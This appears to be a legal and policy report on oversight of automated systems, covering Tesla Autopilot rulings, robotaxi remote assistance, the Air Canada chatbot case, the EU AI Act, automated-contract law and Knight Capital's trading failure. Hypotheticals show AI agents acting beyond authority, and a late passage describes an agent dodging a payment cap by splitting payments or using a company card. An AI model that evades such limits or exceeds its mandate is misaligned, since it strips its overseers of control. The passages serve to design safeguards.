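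Few of these people had used such a system, so the survey measured first impressions. Owners may understand the system better after reading the manual and seeing the car's warnings, though some evidently don't. Genesis Mendoza Martinez died in California in 2023 when his Model S hit a fire engine at about 70 mph, roughly 12 minutes after he had switched on Autopilot. His family's lawsuit said Tesla's advertising had led him to believe he no longer needed to drive. Tesla replied that he had ignored warnings in the manual and the car. The judge called the name Autopilot "plausibly misleading", and Tesla settled before trial in September 2026, according to Carscoops' *Tesla Settles Potentially Costly Lawsuit Over Autopilot Death* (2026).

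California's Department of Motor Vehicles objected to Tesla's marketing, specifically the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" and a claim that the car could make trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat". An administrative judge found the terms misleading and proposed suspending Tesla's manufacturing and dealer licences for 30 days, according to California DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025). The department permanently stayed the manufacturing suspension and gave Tesla 60 days to avoid the dealer suspension. Tesla had already added "(Supervised)" to the name of its more advanced system. It then stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing, and California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026) confirmed that it would keep its licences.

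Tesla has sued to overturn the finding, according to heise online's *Tesla sues California agency over FSD false advertising ruling*. In October 2026 an appeals court threw out an order that had let California customers sue as a group over Tesla's self-driving claims, Claims Journal reports in *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026). California got the name changed about a decade after Tesla introduced it, when millions of people already knew it.

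### When the software is the driver

Cars that need no supervision raised a different legal problem, because road law assigns many duties to the driver. In November 2015 Google asked NHTSA how federal safety standards applied to a car it was designing that had no steering wheel or pedals. NHTSA replied in February 2016 that it would treat Google's self-driving system as the "driver", since none of the occupants would be driving.

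This reading could be applied to standards that require the driver to receive information, although Google would still have to find a way to prove that its software received it. It couldn't be applied to the brake standard, which requires a control that the driver operates by foot, so NHTSA concluded that Google would need an exemption or a new rule. The letter covered only the car's design. It didn't settle whom the police should fine or whom a victim could sue, which are mostly matters of state law.

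The United Kingdom's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 divides the driver's duties among several people and companies. An authorised self-driving entity, usually the manufacturer or software developer, is responsible for how the car drives itself. Some cars have a "user-in-charge", who sits where they can take control. While the system is driving, that person is immune from prosecution for the way the car drives, but must stay fit to drive and still has duties such as insuring the car. Cars with no user-in-charge, such as robotaxis, need a licensed operator to deal with breakdowns and other problems during the journey.

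The Act also sets conditions for handing control back to the user-in-charge. The user must be able to perceive the transition demand and have enough time to prepare, and the car must deal safely with a user who doesn't respond. The user becomes responsible for the driving again only when they take control or the transition period ends. The Act makes it an offence to market a car in a way likely to confuse people about whether it can drive itself. The government plans to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027.

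The United States has no comparable national law. Manufacturers certify that their own cars meet federal standards, and states decide whether driverless cars may operate. Since 2021 NHTSA has required companies to report certain crashes involving automated systems. It has also been removing assumptions about human drivers from individual standards. In 2022 it amended crash-protection rules that assumed every car had a steering wheel, and in 2025 it announced changes to the standards on gear displays, windscreen wipers and lights. Since July 2026, California police have been able to send the manufacturer a notice of a driverless car's traffic violation.

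UN rules are moving beyond Level 3. In January 2026, a UN working party approved a draft global regulation on automated driving systems and sent it for a vote scheduled for June. Under the draft, a manufacturer must present a structured case, with evidence, that its system is safe. Authorities audit the company's safety management, and the company must monitor its cars in use. Most duties fall on an organisation, as in the FAA's proposal for long-distance drone flights.

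### The people who help robotaxis

A driverless robotaxi may still need a person's help. When a Waymo car encounters a confusing situation, such as a blocked road, it can send a question and live camera images to a remote assistant, who might confirm that a lane is closed or suggest a way round. The car's software decides whether to follow the advice and continues to steer and brake. A slow connection can therefore leave the car stopped in the road, but it doesn't cause a loss of control, as it might if someone were driving the car remotely.

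On 20 December 2025 a power cut in San Francisco knocked out traffic lights across much of the city. Waymo's cars could treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes asked an assistant to confirm this. There were enough assistants for ordinary days, but the power cut affected the whole fleet, and so many cars sent requests at once that the assistants fell behind. Cars blocked junctions while they waited.

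In February 2026 senators asked Waymo about this work, and its chief safety officer disclosed that some assistants were in the Philippines. The company later told Senator Ed Markey that about 70 assistants were on duty at any time for roughly 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. That ratio is reasonable if requests are rare and come one at a time, but outsiders can't judge it without knowing how often cars request help. Markey asked several robotaxi companies for that figure, and none provided it. Tesla told him that its staff could also drive a car remotely at low speed as a last resort, so the meaning of "remote assistance" varies somewhat between companies.

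Advice can also be wrong. In January 2026 a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, prompted a human assistant to say whether the school bus ahead had its warning signals on. Federal investigators reported that the assistant mistakenly answered no, and the car acted on that answer and drove past the bus. The assistant wasn't driving and nobody was in the driver's seat, but Waymo still depended on a person to notice the signals in time.

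### Are levels a good basis for rules?

The engineer Philip Koopman and other critics object that SAE's levels describe a system's design, not its safety. A carefully designed Level 2 system may be much safer than a carelessly designed Level 4 one. The levels are also a poor guide to what people can actually do. Level 2 covers both a simple lane-centring system and one that handles most of a journey through a city, although drivers probably find it much harder to stay alert with the second. SAE presents the scale as a technical description, not as law.

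Uber's test car illustrates the problem. Under SAE's approach, a prototype designed for Level 4 counts as Level 4 even while it needs a safety operator, so Vasquez was doing a Level 2 driver's job in a highly automated car. The law journal article *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels* discusses whether the car belonged at Level 3 or 4 and whether anyone could reasonably have responded instantly. The second question depends on Vasquez's training, working hours and distractions, none of which is part of the level.

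Levels can also create a poor incentive, because a company can avoid stricter rules by leaving the driver responsible, even if the driver has little left to do. Tesla told California officials that its Full Self-Driving system was Level 2, which kept it outside the state's permit and reporting rules for autonomous vehicles. After its Tempe investigation, the NTSB told a Senate committee that regulators should not overlook partial automation in their eagerness for fully driverless cars.

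The best defence of the levels is that they make clear who has which duty. A Level 2 driver cannot excuse a crash by saying that the car was driving, and the maker of a Level 3 system cannot say that the driver should have been watching the road. Without an agreed boundary, each could blame the other after every crash. Rule-makers who design similar scales for AI agents will want the same clarity. But a duty helps prevent crashes only if the person can carry it out, so a regulator also needs evidence about whether drivers can.

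The UK Act keeps SAE's most useful boundary but not its numbered levels. A car counts as driving itself only if nobody has to monitor it in order to intervene immediately, and the government must be satisfied that it can drive itself safely and legally. The driver remains responsible for cars that don't meet this test. The rule is clear, but it doesn't solve the problem NHTSA found in Tesla's crashes, where many drivers weren't watching the road even though they had a duty to.

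## What do rules written for chatbots and advisory software miss when a system acts?

A driver supervising a car may have only a second or two to correct its mistake, but someone reading a chatbot's answer can take their time and then ignore it. Rules for chatbots and advisory software rely on that freedom. They are written for cases where a person reads the system's output and then decides what to do. The reader is the main safeguard, so most of the rules try to help the reader judge the output well. An AI agent can carry out its own output, possibly without anyone reading it first.

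### The chatbot's promise to Jake Moffatt

When Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot answered that customers could claim the reduction up to 90 days after the airline issued the ticket. Moffatt bought tickets and applied for the reduction after travelling. The airline refused because its policy, explained on a page linked in the chatbot's answer, ruled out claims after travel.

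In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal ruled mostly for Moffatt. Air Canada had argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission", treated the chatbot as part of the airline's website, and awarded C$650.88 in damages plus interest and fees.

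To win a claim of negligent misrepresentation, Moffatt had to show that Air Canada owed its customer a duty of care, that it carelessly made an untrue or misleading statement, and that Moffatt reasonably relied on the statement and suffered a loss as a result. These requirements suit a chatbot because the company that can correct the chatbot bears the loss from a wrong answer, and customers don't have to check one part of a website against another. Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, describes the decision as an incremental step from earlier cases about pre-programmed tools. But it is not a strong precedent, because Air Canada never produced the contract terms it wanted to rely on, and the law scholar Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, called it a low-level decision with rather superficial analysis.

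Suppose the airline had used an agent that could issue refunds and change bookings. Moffatt asks the same question, and the agent immediately pays out C$650.88 against the airline's policy. Moffatt has no loss to claim for, but the airline has lost money. Whether it can recover the money depends on questions that did not arise in the real case, such as whether it had authorised the agent to make exceptions and whether Moffatt had reason to think the payment was a mistake.

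Or suppose the agent cancels Moffatt's return ticket to rebook it at the lower fare, then finds that no seats are left. Moffatt is stuck in Toronto but hasn't relied on a false statement. The airline would probably still be responsible. A tribunal that refuses to treat a chatbot as a separate legal entity is unlikely to treat an agent as one, and Moffatt could sue for breach of contract. But the airline might argue that asking for the cheaper fare gave it permission to cancel.

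The 2024 decision also gives little guidance on what the airline should have done differently, because it only requires reasonable care to make statements accurate. For a cancellation, reasonable care might mean asking Moffatt to confirm, reserving the new seat before giving up the old one, or not letting the agent cancel tickets at all. Such precautions matter because damages paid months later would not get Moffatt home that day.

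### Telling people that they are dealing with AI

Disclosure rules are also meant to help the reader. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required providers to design AI systems so that people who interact with them directly know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*.

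The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain that disclosure lets people make informed decisions about a system's outputs and avoid relying on them too much. For most systems, one prominent notice before the first interaction is likely to be enough.

The guidelines ask more of agents. An agent that makes bookings, negotiates or buys things should disclose that it is an AI system and whom it is acting for. It should also identify itself to its user at key steps, such as authorisation and reporting. If the provider can't predict whether the agent will deal with other people, the provider should design it to identify itself wherever such contact is reasonably likely. A supplier emailed by the invoice agent would then know which company it was acting for and that no employee had written the email, and could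 telephone the company before agreeing to a disputed amount.

Naming the person or company behind the agent seems to go further than Article 50, which only requires that people know they are interacting with AI. A provider could contest this because the guidelines are non-binding and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The European Commission's *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026), dated 20 July, also states that the guidelines will apply only after formal adoption, once all translations are ready.

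A more basic limit of disclosure is that it works only if it reaches a person who still has a choice. The guidelines exclude exchanges between machines whose outputs are not meant to reach anyone. When the invoice agent sends a payment order to the bank's software, nobody gets a notice. A traveller who learns that an AI system has cancelled a ticket can no longer prevent the cancellation. Disclosure at the authorisation step is more useful because it reaches the agent's user before the agent acts.

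### The right to a human decision

European data protection law provides for human involvement more directly. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It makes exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions authorised by law. Where an organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person affected can still demand human intervention and contest the decision. Under European regulators' guidance, human involvement must be more than a "token gesture", and the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the result.

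This assumes that somebody can identify the decision. Suppose an agent handling a loan application requests a payslip, finds it unreadable, asks again, gets no reply and closes the file. Each step looks like routine administration, but the agent has in effect refused the loan. In 2023 the Court of Justice held that a credit agency's automated score could itself count as a decision when a lender relied heavily on it. A court could use similar reasoning to treat the agent's steps as a decision, but only after the applicant had found out what happened and complained.

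There is also good reason to doubt that a reviewer provides much protection even when the system only gives advice. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, surveyed 41 policies on how governments use algorithms. Some restrict decisions made solely by computer, some emphasise that officials may disagree with the computer, and others require human involvement to be meaningful. Green found that all of these assume, without testing, that people can oversee algorithms effectively, and that the evidence suggests they cannot. People follow bad recommendations, and the ones they override are often good. Explaining how the algorithm works does not reliably help.

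Working conditions make oversight harder. Hindi (2025), in *Green*, quotes Green as saying that overseers are often "on a tight schedule" with many cases to review. Green worries more that a human reviewer creates a false sense of security. An agency may adopt a faulty algorithm because somebody will check its results, and when the results are bad, the agency and the vendor can both blame the reviewer.

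Green studied advice to governments, so the findings don't automatically transfer to a company's AI agent. Some of an agent's mistakes, such as cancelling a traveller's flight, are easier to notice than a slightly biased score. But in the cases Green reviewed, nothing happened until an official decided, and an agent's overseer may not have that advantage. Green would require agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, show evidence that the proposed oversight works, and submit both to public review before adopting the algorithm. This would suit agents better than adding another reviewer, because the checking happens before the system is in use.

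### Article 14, clause by clause

The AI Act's main oversight rule, Article 14, covers only "high-risk" systems. Most of these are either safety components of regulated products or systems intended for one of eight sensitive areas, including employment, education and access to essential services. Article 14 would usually cover an agent that recruits staff, but probably not one that pays suppliers.

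One employer with 400 applicants for a job might buy software that ranks them and leaves the other steps to a recruiter. Another might let an agent rank them, email the rejections and book interviews with the best candidates. The European Commission's *Article 14*, an official copy of the text as amended in July 2026, lists five things the provider must enable the overseer to do, "as appropriate and proportionate".

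Clause (a) concerns understanding the system's capacities and limitations and monitoring it for anomalies. A recruiter who learns that the ranking software undervalues career breaks can look again at those applicants before anyone hears from the company. That knowledge helps the agent's overseer much less unless the rejections are held long enough for someone to see them. The agent's limitations also depend on which tools the employer has connected to it, and the provider may not know which ones those are.

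Clause (b) requires that the overseer be able to remain aware of automation bias, "in particular" when a system provides information or recommendations for people's decisions. With the ranking software, the recruiter can accept the list without thinking. An agent that sends the rejections gives the recruiter no recommendation to accept, but the recruiter may trust it too much when setting its permissions or reading its report that the task went well. Awareness is a weak remedy in both cases, since training and instructions did not prevent automation bias among pilots.

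Clause (c) requires that the overseer can interpret the output correctly. A score of 71 needs interpretation because it might measure an applicant's skills or only a resemblance to people the company hired before. A rejection email is already clear, but to oversee it, the recruiter needs to know why the agent wrote it and what else the agent did with the application. That requires a record of the agent's steps that the recruiter can read before the email goes out.

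Clause (d) fits advice best. The overseer must be able to decide not to use the system, or to "disregard, override or reverse" its output. With a ranking, the recruiter can do any of these by choosing different people. But if the system sends rejections itself, the recruiter can override one only before it goes out, and disregarding it achieves nothing once the applicant has read it. Reversing it may still be possible, with an apology and an invitation to interview, unless the applicant has taken another job.

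Finally, clause (e) requires a way to intervene or to halt the system "in a safe state", such as a stop button. Ranking software stopped halfway has affected nobody, but stopping the agent after 200 rejections leaves the same kind of half-finished work as stopping the invoice agent midway.

Gardhouse and colleagues conclude that Article 14 rests on the naive assumption that overseers can follow an agent's actions in real time and that stopping the agent or reversing its actions is technically feasible. This criticism is fair for an agent that acts at full speed, but less so for one whose software holds every rejection email until a recruiter approves it, because the recruiter can read and disregard the email just like the output of advisory software. Article 14 also requires oversight to be commensurate with a system's risks and level of autonomy, so an authority could reasonably read it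 as requiring such a hold.

Under Article 14, when an AI system identifies someone remotely from biometric data, such as their face, the deployer may not act on the match until two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum. Article 14 does not expressly require even one person to confirm other systems' decisions, such as a job rejection, before they go out.

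### The provider designs it, but who switches it on?

Article 14 applies to providers, who can build oversight into the system or specify measures for the deployer to carry out. Gardhouse and colleagues found that the Act requires little of deployers. They must assign oversight to competent people with suitable training and authority, follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, and suspend it when certain serious risks arise. In the researchers' reading, deployers do not have to implement the full oversight measures that providers must specify.

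The provider of the recruiting agent could therefore include an approval screen and advise employers to use it, and an employer could leave it off without clearly breaking the Act. But the provider's instructions must describe the oversight measures, so a court might decide that an employer who ignores those measures is not following the instructions. Gardhouse and colleagues accept that there is a duty to follow instructions but doubt that it clearly extends to setting up complex oversight. This gap matters less with advisory software, because a recruiter still reads the list even if the employer sets up no oversight, whereas an agent may then act without anyone reviewing its choices.

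To help users detect the underlying model's failures, providers need to know how it behaves. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the Act doesn't make model developers disclose enough for providers to do this. Companies that make the tools an agent uses, such as a calendar or payment service, often fall outside the Act's main roles.

### A purpose and a product fixed in advance

Whether Article 14 applies depends largely on a system's "intended purpose", the use for which the provider supplies it. This test works well for software that only ranks job applicants but is much harder to apply to an agent sold for general office work. The AAIF's *The EU AI Act and the new rules for building AI agents* gives the example of an agent that summarises documents. Few duties apply until somebody connects it to hiring records and asks it to rank applicants.

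According to Gardhouse and colleagues, the Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 treat a general-purpose system as high-risk unless the provider consistently excludes high-risk uses in its instructions, contracts and other material. One sentence in the terms of service is not enough if that material suggests such uses are feasible and foreseeable. A company that changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties. Under the 2026 amendments, the original provider must then give that company documents, information about known failures and technical access, unless the original provider has clearly specified that nobody should adapt the system for high-risk use.

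All of this assumes that a person chooses the new purpose. An employer might tell an agent to "deal with the HR inbox", which includes job applications, and the agent might start sorting the applicants because that seemed helpful. Nobody would have modified the product or decided to use it for recruitment. Classification is difficult even without this complication. Gardhouse and colleagues cite a study in which experts could not conclusively classify nearly 40% of 106 uses of AI.

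The Act also borrows from product safety law the idea that a provider should check a system before selling it. The provider usually does this itself, without a regulator's approval. Some duties apply after the sale, including monitoring, incident reports and a new assessment after a substantial modification. But as Gardhouse and colleagues point out, an agent's risks depend on its tools, its permissions and where it works, and the employer can change all of these after the sale.

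Testing before sale is also hard when a task has no single right answer. The Act requires high-risk systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, which suits image recognition because testers can compare the system's answers with known ones. Gardhouse and colleagues contrast this with an agent that allocates scarce housing assistance and must balance efficiency, fairness and local priorities. Two careful officials might allocate the same assistance differently, so testers would have no agreed answers for scoring the agent.

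### What guidance and standards can still fix

The Commission replies in *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* that the Act's existing definitions are "sufficient to cover AI agents". This limited claim is convincing, since the Act defines an AI system partly by its autonomy and lists among its outputs decisions that can influence "physical or virtual environments". Other laws also apply. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Panai, Feliciano and colleagues, 2026) points to the GDPR and the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, and Cihon argues in *Chilling autonomy* that existing laws on AI, liability, consumer protection and cybercrime already give governments ways to encourage agents that people can oversee.

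A definition can cover a new system even if the duties attached to the definition don't suit it. In the United States, for example, drones counted as aircraft, so their operators fell under a rule requiring a 30-minute fuel reserve. The Commission calls its thinking on agents "only preliminary".

There is still time to make the rules fit agents better, because the EU has delayed its requirements for high-risk AI systems. The amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates. High-risk systems in sensitive areas such as employment and education must comply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and those built into regulated products from 2 August 2028. Late technical standards were a main reason for the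 delay. Until December 2027, an agent that rejects job applicants in Europe may have to disclose that it is an AI system, but Article 14 does not yet require its provider to make human oversight possible.

Guidance for the new deadlines is coming. *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* lists planned Commission guidelines on applying the high-risk requirements, and *Human oversight guideline*, from Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA, covers Article 14. The Commission's disclosure guidelines are an encouraging precedent because they take a rule that suited chatbots and set out what an agent should disclose, to whom and when. The Commission could do the same for Article 14 by explaining that an overseer can "override" a rejection only if the system holds the rejection before it takes effect.

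Standards may be less specific. Gardhouse and colleagues found that existing ones do not yet adequately reflect how agents differ from other software, and that the accuracy standard offers methods but sets no passing threshold. Neither guidance nor a standard can create a duty that the Act lacks. If courts accept the narrow reading of deployers' duties, it would take another amendment to make employers use an approval screen, even if the Commission persuaded every provider to include one.

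## What do rules for automated contracts and trading assume?

Rules for chatbots and advisory software assume that a person reads the output before it has any effect. Commercial law no longer requires this, because shops, manufacturers and stock traders have let computers place and accept orders for decades. Contract law determines who must honour a deal that no person saw. Financial regulation also requires limits in the trading software to block the worst orders before they reach the market.

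### The "electronic agent" of 1999

The National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws wrote the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999) for American states to adopt. Under the Act, a bookseller whose website sells a book overnight cannot argue that it never agreed to the sale because its staff were asleep. The Act calls the website's software an "electronic agent", meaning a program that a person uses to start an action or respond to messages without human review. Two such programs can make a binding contract with each other even if nobody knew about it.

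Every state except New York has adopted the Act, according to the law firm Proskauer's article *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 has a similar rule. Under the text in the U.S. Code (2011), a court can't refuse to enforce a contract solely because electronic agents took part, provided their actions are "legally attributable to the person to be bound".

The official comments on the 1999 Act describe an electronic agent as a tool, and whoever uses a tool is generally responsible for the results. Despite its name, it isn't like an estate agent or other human representative. The intention a contract needs comes from how people program and use the machine. In one of the comments' examples, a car maker's computer automatically orders parts when the information it receives falls within limits programmed in advance. The car maker's staff made the real decision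 when they set those limits.

Unusually, the drafters wrote down the oversight assumption behind this reasoning, which was that an electronic agent could perform only within "the technical strictures of its preset programming". They also foresaw that artificial intelligence might produce software able to act "autonomously, and not just automatically", and said courts could interpret the definition of an electronic agent accordingly.

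An AI agent therefore probably fits the definition. If the invoice agent accepts a supplier's discount for early payment, the company can't get out of the deal just because no employee saw it. But the finance manager who told the agent to "sort out the rest" never set limits like the car maker's. The Act also leaves the law of mistake largely unchanged, so it doesn't settle what happens when software makes a deal its user would never have wanted.

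### The UN's answer to unexpected actions

In July 2024 UNCITRAL, the UN's commission on international trade law, adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting for countries to enact. It covers both deterministic systems, which always give the same output for the same input, and systems that don't, such as those using AI (UNCITRAL, 2025). According to the accompanying guide, AI systems can work towards set objectives instead of only performing set actions.

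Unless the parties have agreed otherwise, Article 7 attributes a system's action to the person who uses the system for that purpose, even if the result was unexpected. When it is unclear who the user is, the guide suggests considering who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. The model law doesn't require anyone to supervise the system, but it allows other laws to do so.

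Under Article 8, which is optional, the other party can't rely on an action if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew, or should have known, that the user didn't expect it. Suppose an agent is meant to replace two faulty printers but orders 400. A supplier who normally sells the company two printers a year should probably have realised that something was wrong, so the company could refuse delivery. If the agent orders four, the supplier has no reason for suspicion and the company has to pay.

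The first condition is harder to apply to an AI agent than to older software. A company that knows its agent chooses its own methods can't easily claim that it couldn't have expected a strange choice. UNCITRAL's guide calls for an objective judgement based on factors such as the type of transaction and trade customs. It adds that information about the system's design may be relevant, although users might not readily understand it. The drafters considered a general rule for working out what a user intended or knew when software acts alone, but they left that question to judges.

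The model law has no force until a country enacts it. Bertuzzi (2025) reported that the European Commission was considering whether to build it into EU law or rely on softer tools, such as voluntary contract terms. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) contains terms of this kind, drafted for the European Law Institute, which had not adopted them as of the May draft.

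### A trade at 250 times the market price

Judges in Singapore had to decide what a company "knew" when its software traded on its own. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and used its own program to place most of the orders that kept the market active. On 13 April 2017 Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to update the program. The program could no longer read prices on other exchanges, so it stopped placing new orders to trade Ether for Bitcoin. The supply of orders slowly ran down, and by 19 April so few remained that the exchange's software flagged two customers who had borrowed Ether as possibly unable to repay it. It then automatically bought Ether for them at the best price available.

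That price came from B2C2, a trading firm. Its director, Maxime Boonen, had programmed its software to fall back on a price of 10 Bitcoin per Ether whenever it couldn't find enough real orders. The market price was about 0.04 Bitcoin. B2C2 sold about 309 Ether for about 3,092 Bitcoin in 13 trades. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), Quoine argued before the Singapore Court of Appeal that its customers had traded by mistake and that B2C2 knew it, which can invalidate a contract. A court would normally ask what each side knew when they made the contract, but nobody at B2C2 knew about these trades until they were over. Four of the five judges therefore asked whether the programmer, Boonen, knew or should have known that only somebody making a mistake would ever accept his price, and whether he meant to exploit such a mistake. They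 also considered anything that he or whoever was running the program learned before the trades.

The majority accepted that Boonen had chosen the price mainly to keep the software running and to protect his firm if something unexpected happened. The trades were therefore valid, and Quoine had broken its contract by cancelling them.

The fifth judge, Jonathan Mance, would have asked what an honest and reasonable trader would have understood on learning the circumstances. That was fairly clear, since Boonen emailed Quoine the next morning about a "Major Quoine database breakdown". Mance wrote that "Computers are outworkers, not overlords", and he did not think that using them bound people to the results of an obvious malfunction. The majority replied that both sides had chosen to trade by algorithm and had not bargained for a right to review the results.

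The majority's approach gives traders more certainty, but it also let B2C2 claim damages for losing a windfall of about 3,080 Bitcoin that began with a forgotten update. Later courts may have some room to depart from this approach, because the majority also found that the customers were mistaken about how the exchange would work, not about the terms of the trades, and said this might have been enough to decide the point.

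### Whose knowledge counts when the agent chooses the method?

The majority could look to Boonen's state of mind because B2C2's program was deterministic, so his decisions when writing it explained what it later did. The trial judge had expected the law to develop further for computers that might be said to have "a mind of their own". *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law* asks whose mental state is relevant when a non-deterministic system makes a contract with no human involved at the time.

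Suppose a supplier's website lists a €1,400 pump at €14 by mistake, and an AI purchasing agent told to reduce maintenance costs buys fifty. The developer that trained the underlying model knew nothing about pumps. The provider that built the agent gave it a tool for placing orders but no rule about suspicious prices. The manager set the goal but did not supervise the purchase. On the majority's test, none of them knew of the mistake or meant to exploit it, so the supplier might have to honour the sale, even though almost any human buyer would have noticed the error.

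The agent's log might even contain the words "this price is probably wrong". But the law treats the agent as a tool with no knowledge of its own, so a court would have to decide whether to attribute those words to the manager. If the court considered only what the manager actually knew, a manager who read the log and let the purchase continue would be worse off than one who never opened it, unless the second manager had deliberately avoided looking. Reed and colleagues describe a similar problem in regulation, where a firm that monitors thoroughly produces evidence against itself, while one that monitors minimally can plead ignorance.

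Mance's approach avoids this problem because a court would ask what a reasonable buyer would conclude about a €14 pump, regardless of who read the log. This seems the better test for AI agents, although judges would have to guard against hindsight when the error is less obvious, as when a €1,400 pump is listed at €900.

### Limits on trading software

Sorting out losses afterwards is not enough in financial markets, because software can place thousands of orders before anyone notices a fault. In 2010 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule. According to a summary on the legal news site Mondaq, the rule requires brokers with direct access to a market to have controls that address erroneous orders, duplicate orders, and orders that exceed pre-set credit and capital limits. The broker must generally control these limits itself, so that customers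 can't loosen them.

Since 2018, the EU's rules under MiFID II, its main law on financial markets, have required firms to test trading algorithms away from the live market and introduce them cautiously, with limits on such things as position size. Firms' systems must block orders whose price, value or volume is outside set bounds, and must limit the number of messages sent to an exchange. If a strategy repeats too many times, the system must disable it until a designated employee turns it back on.

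Firms must also monitor their algorithms in real time and be able to cancel all their unexecuted orders immediately with a "kill switch". Somebody has to decide when to use the switch, and it can't undo a completed trade. People only have to choose sensible figures for the order limits beforehand. Software can then block an oversized order even if nobody is watching.

### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

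Knight Capital, an American stockbroker, showed what can happen when such limits don't work. The regulator, the SEC, set out its findings in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). In late July 2012, Knight was preparing for a new programme at the New York Stock Exchange by updating the software that sent its orders to market. A technician copied the new code to seven servers but missed an eighth, and nobody checked, as Feldman notes in a brief on the case.

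The eighth server still contained code that Knight had stopped using years earlier. That code split a customer's order into smaller ones and was originally able to stop sending them once the whole order was filled. Programmers had since moved the part that tracked how much of the order had been filled, and never retested the rest.

From about 8 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system sent Knight's staff 97 emails that mentioned an error. Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff did not act on them. When the market opened at 9:30, customers' orders activated the old code. According to UNSW's *SEC charges Knight Capital with violations of market access rule*, Knight's system could no longer detect when it had filled an order, so it kept sending more orders.

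Staff tried to find the fault while the system was still trading. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working properly, which activated the old code there too. By the time they stopped the orders, about 45 minutes after the market opened, 212 customer orders had produced more than four million trades. Knight had unwanted positions of about $6.65 billion, counting both shares it had bought and shares it had sold without owning them. The Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital's massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013) reports that the company lost more than $460 million and came close to bankruptcy.

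In October 2013 Knight agreed to pay $12 million in the first enforcement case under the market access rule. The SEC (2013) found that Knight lacked adequate safeguards against erroneous orders and had not properly reviewed its existing controls. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares accumulated, but had not connected the limit to the software that sent orders. A separate system displayed the firm's positions but relied on people to notice a problem. WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*, a law firm's summary, also mentions controls that halt a system when it behaves abnormally.

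Knight's positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second, so a working $2 million limit would probably have stopped the trading within seconds. A kill switch would have helped less, because somebody would still have had to realise that stopping everything was better than trying to repair it, while Knight lost an average of about $10 million a minute.

### Would the same limits work for AI agents?

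The company with 200 unpaid invoices could adopt most of these controls with little change. Suppose the invoices total €200,000.

| Trading control | Version for the invoice agent | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum order size | No payment above €5,000 | A fraudster receives €4,000 |
| Limit on total exposure | No more than €50,000 a day | The agent loses up to €50,000 before the limit stops it |
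| Limit on messages | No more than 20 payments an hour | One payment goes to the wrong supplier |
| Kill switch | Cancel all payments not yet sent | The money has already left the account |

The first three controls carry over well because payment software can enforce them regardless of why the agent acted. They work even if the agent isn't deterministic and the finance manager isn't watching. The payroll agent at Terminal 3 already works under a similar limit. Such limits reduce the possible loss but don't prevent every bad payment, and stricter ones slow the work. With a daily limit of €50,000, the company would need at least four days to pay all its invoices.

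These limits work because every trading order has a price and a quantity, which the broker's system can check before the order reaches the market. Payments also have an amount to check, but much of an agent's other work does not. If the invoice agent emails a supplier and accepts responsibility for a disputed €80,000 debt, a limit on messages counts that as one email. The company could block the agent's emails or hold them for approval, but no spending cap would detect the problem. The problem is harder with an open-ended task such as "improve our relations with suppliers", where nobody can say in advance what harm to measure.

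An agent that chooses its own method may also find a way around a limit. If the payment software blocks an €8,000 payment, the agent might split it into two payments of €4,000, or use a company card through its browser. The daily limit prevents this only if all payment methods count towards the same total. Reed and colleagues warn that training may encourage agents to get around guardrails that keep them from their goals. As with approval rules, the limit should therefore be built into the payment system, much as American brokers must keep control of their own limits.

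### What financial regulators have said

Financial regulators have begun to discuss AI agents, mostly in general terms. FINRA, the industry body that supervises American brokers, warned in its annual oversight report of December 2025 that agents might act without human approval or beyond the authority their users meant to give them. It suggested that firms consider restricting what agents can do, tracking their actions, and deciding where to require a human in the loop. This approach resembles that of the market access rule, but FINRA's suggestions set no new requirements.

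Reed and colleagues report that the approach published by Britain's Financial Conduct Authority suggested that a firm could not excuse a failure by blaming an autonomous AI system, though the authority's 2026 Mills Review left the matter to future liability reform.

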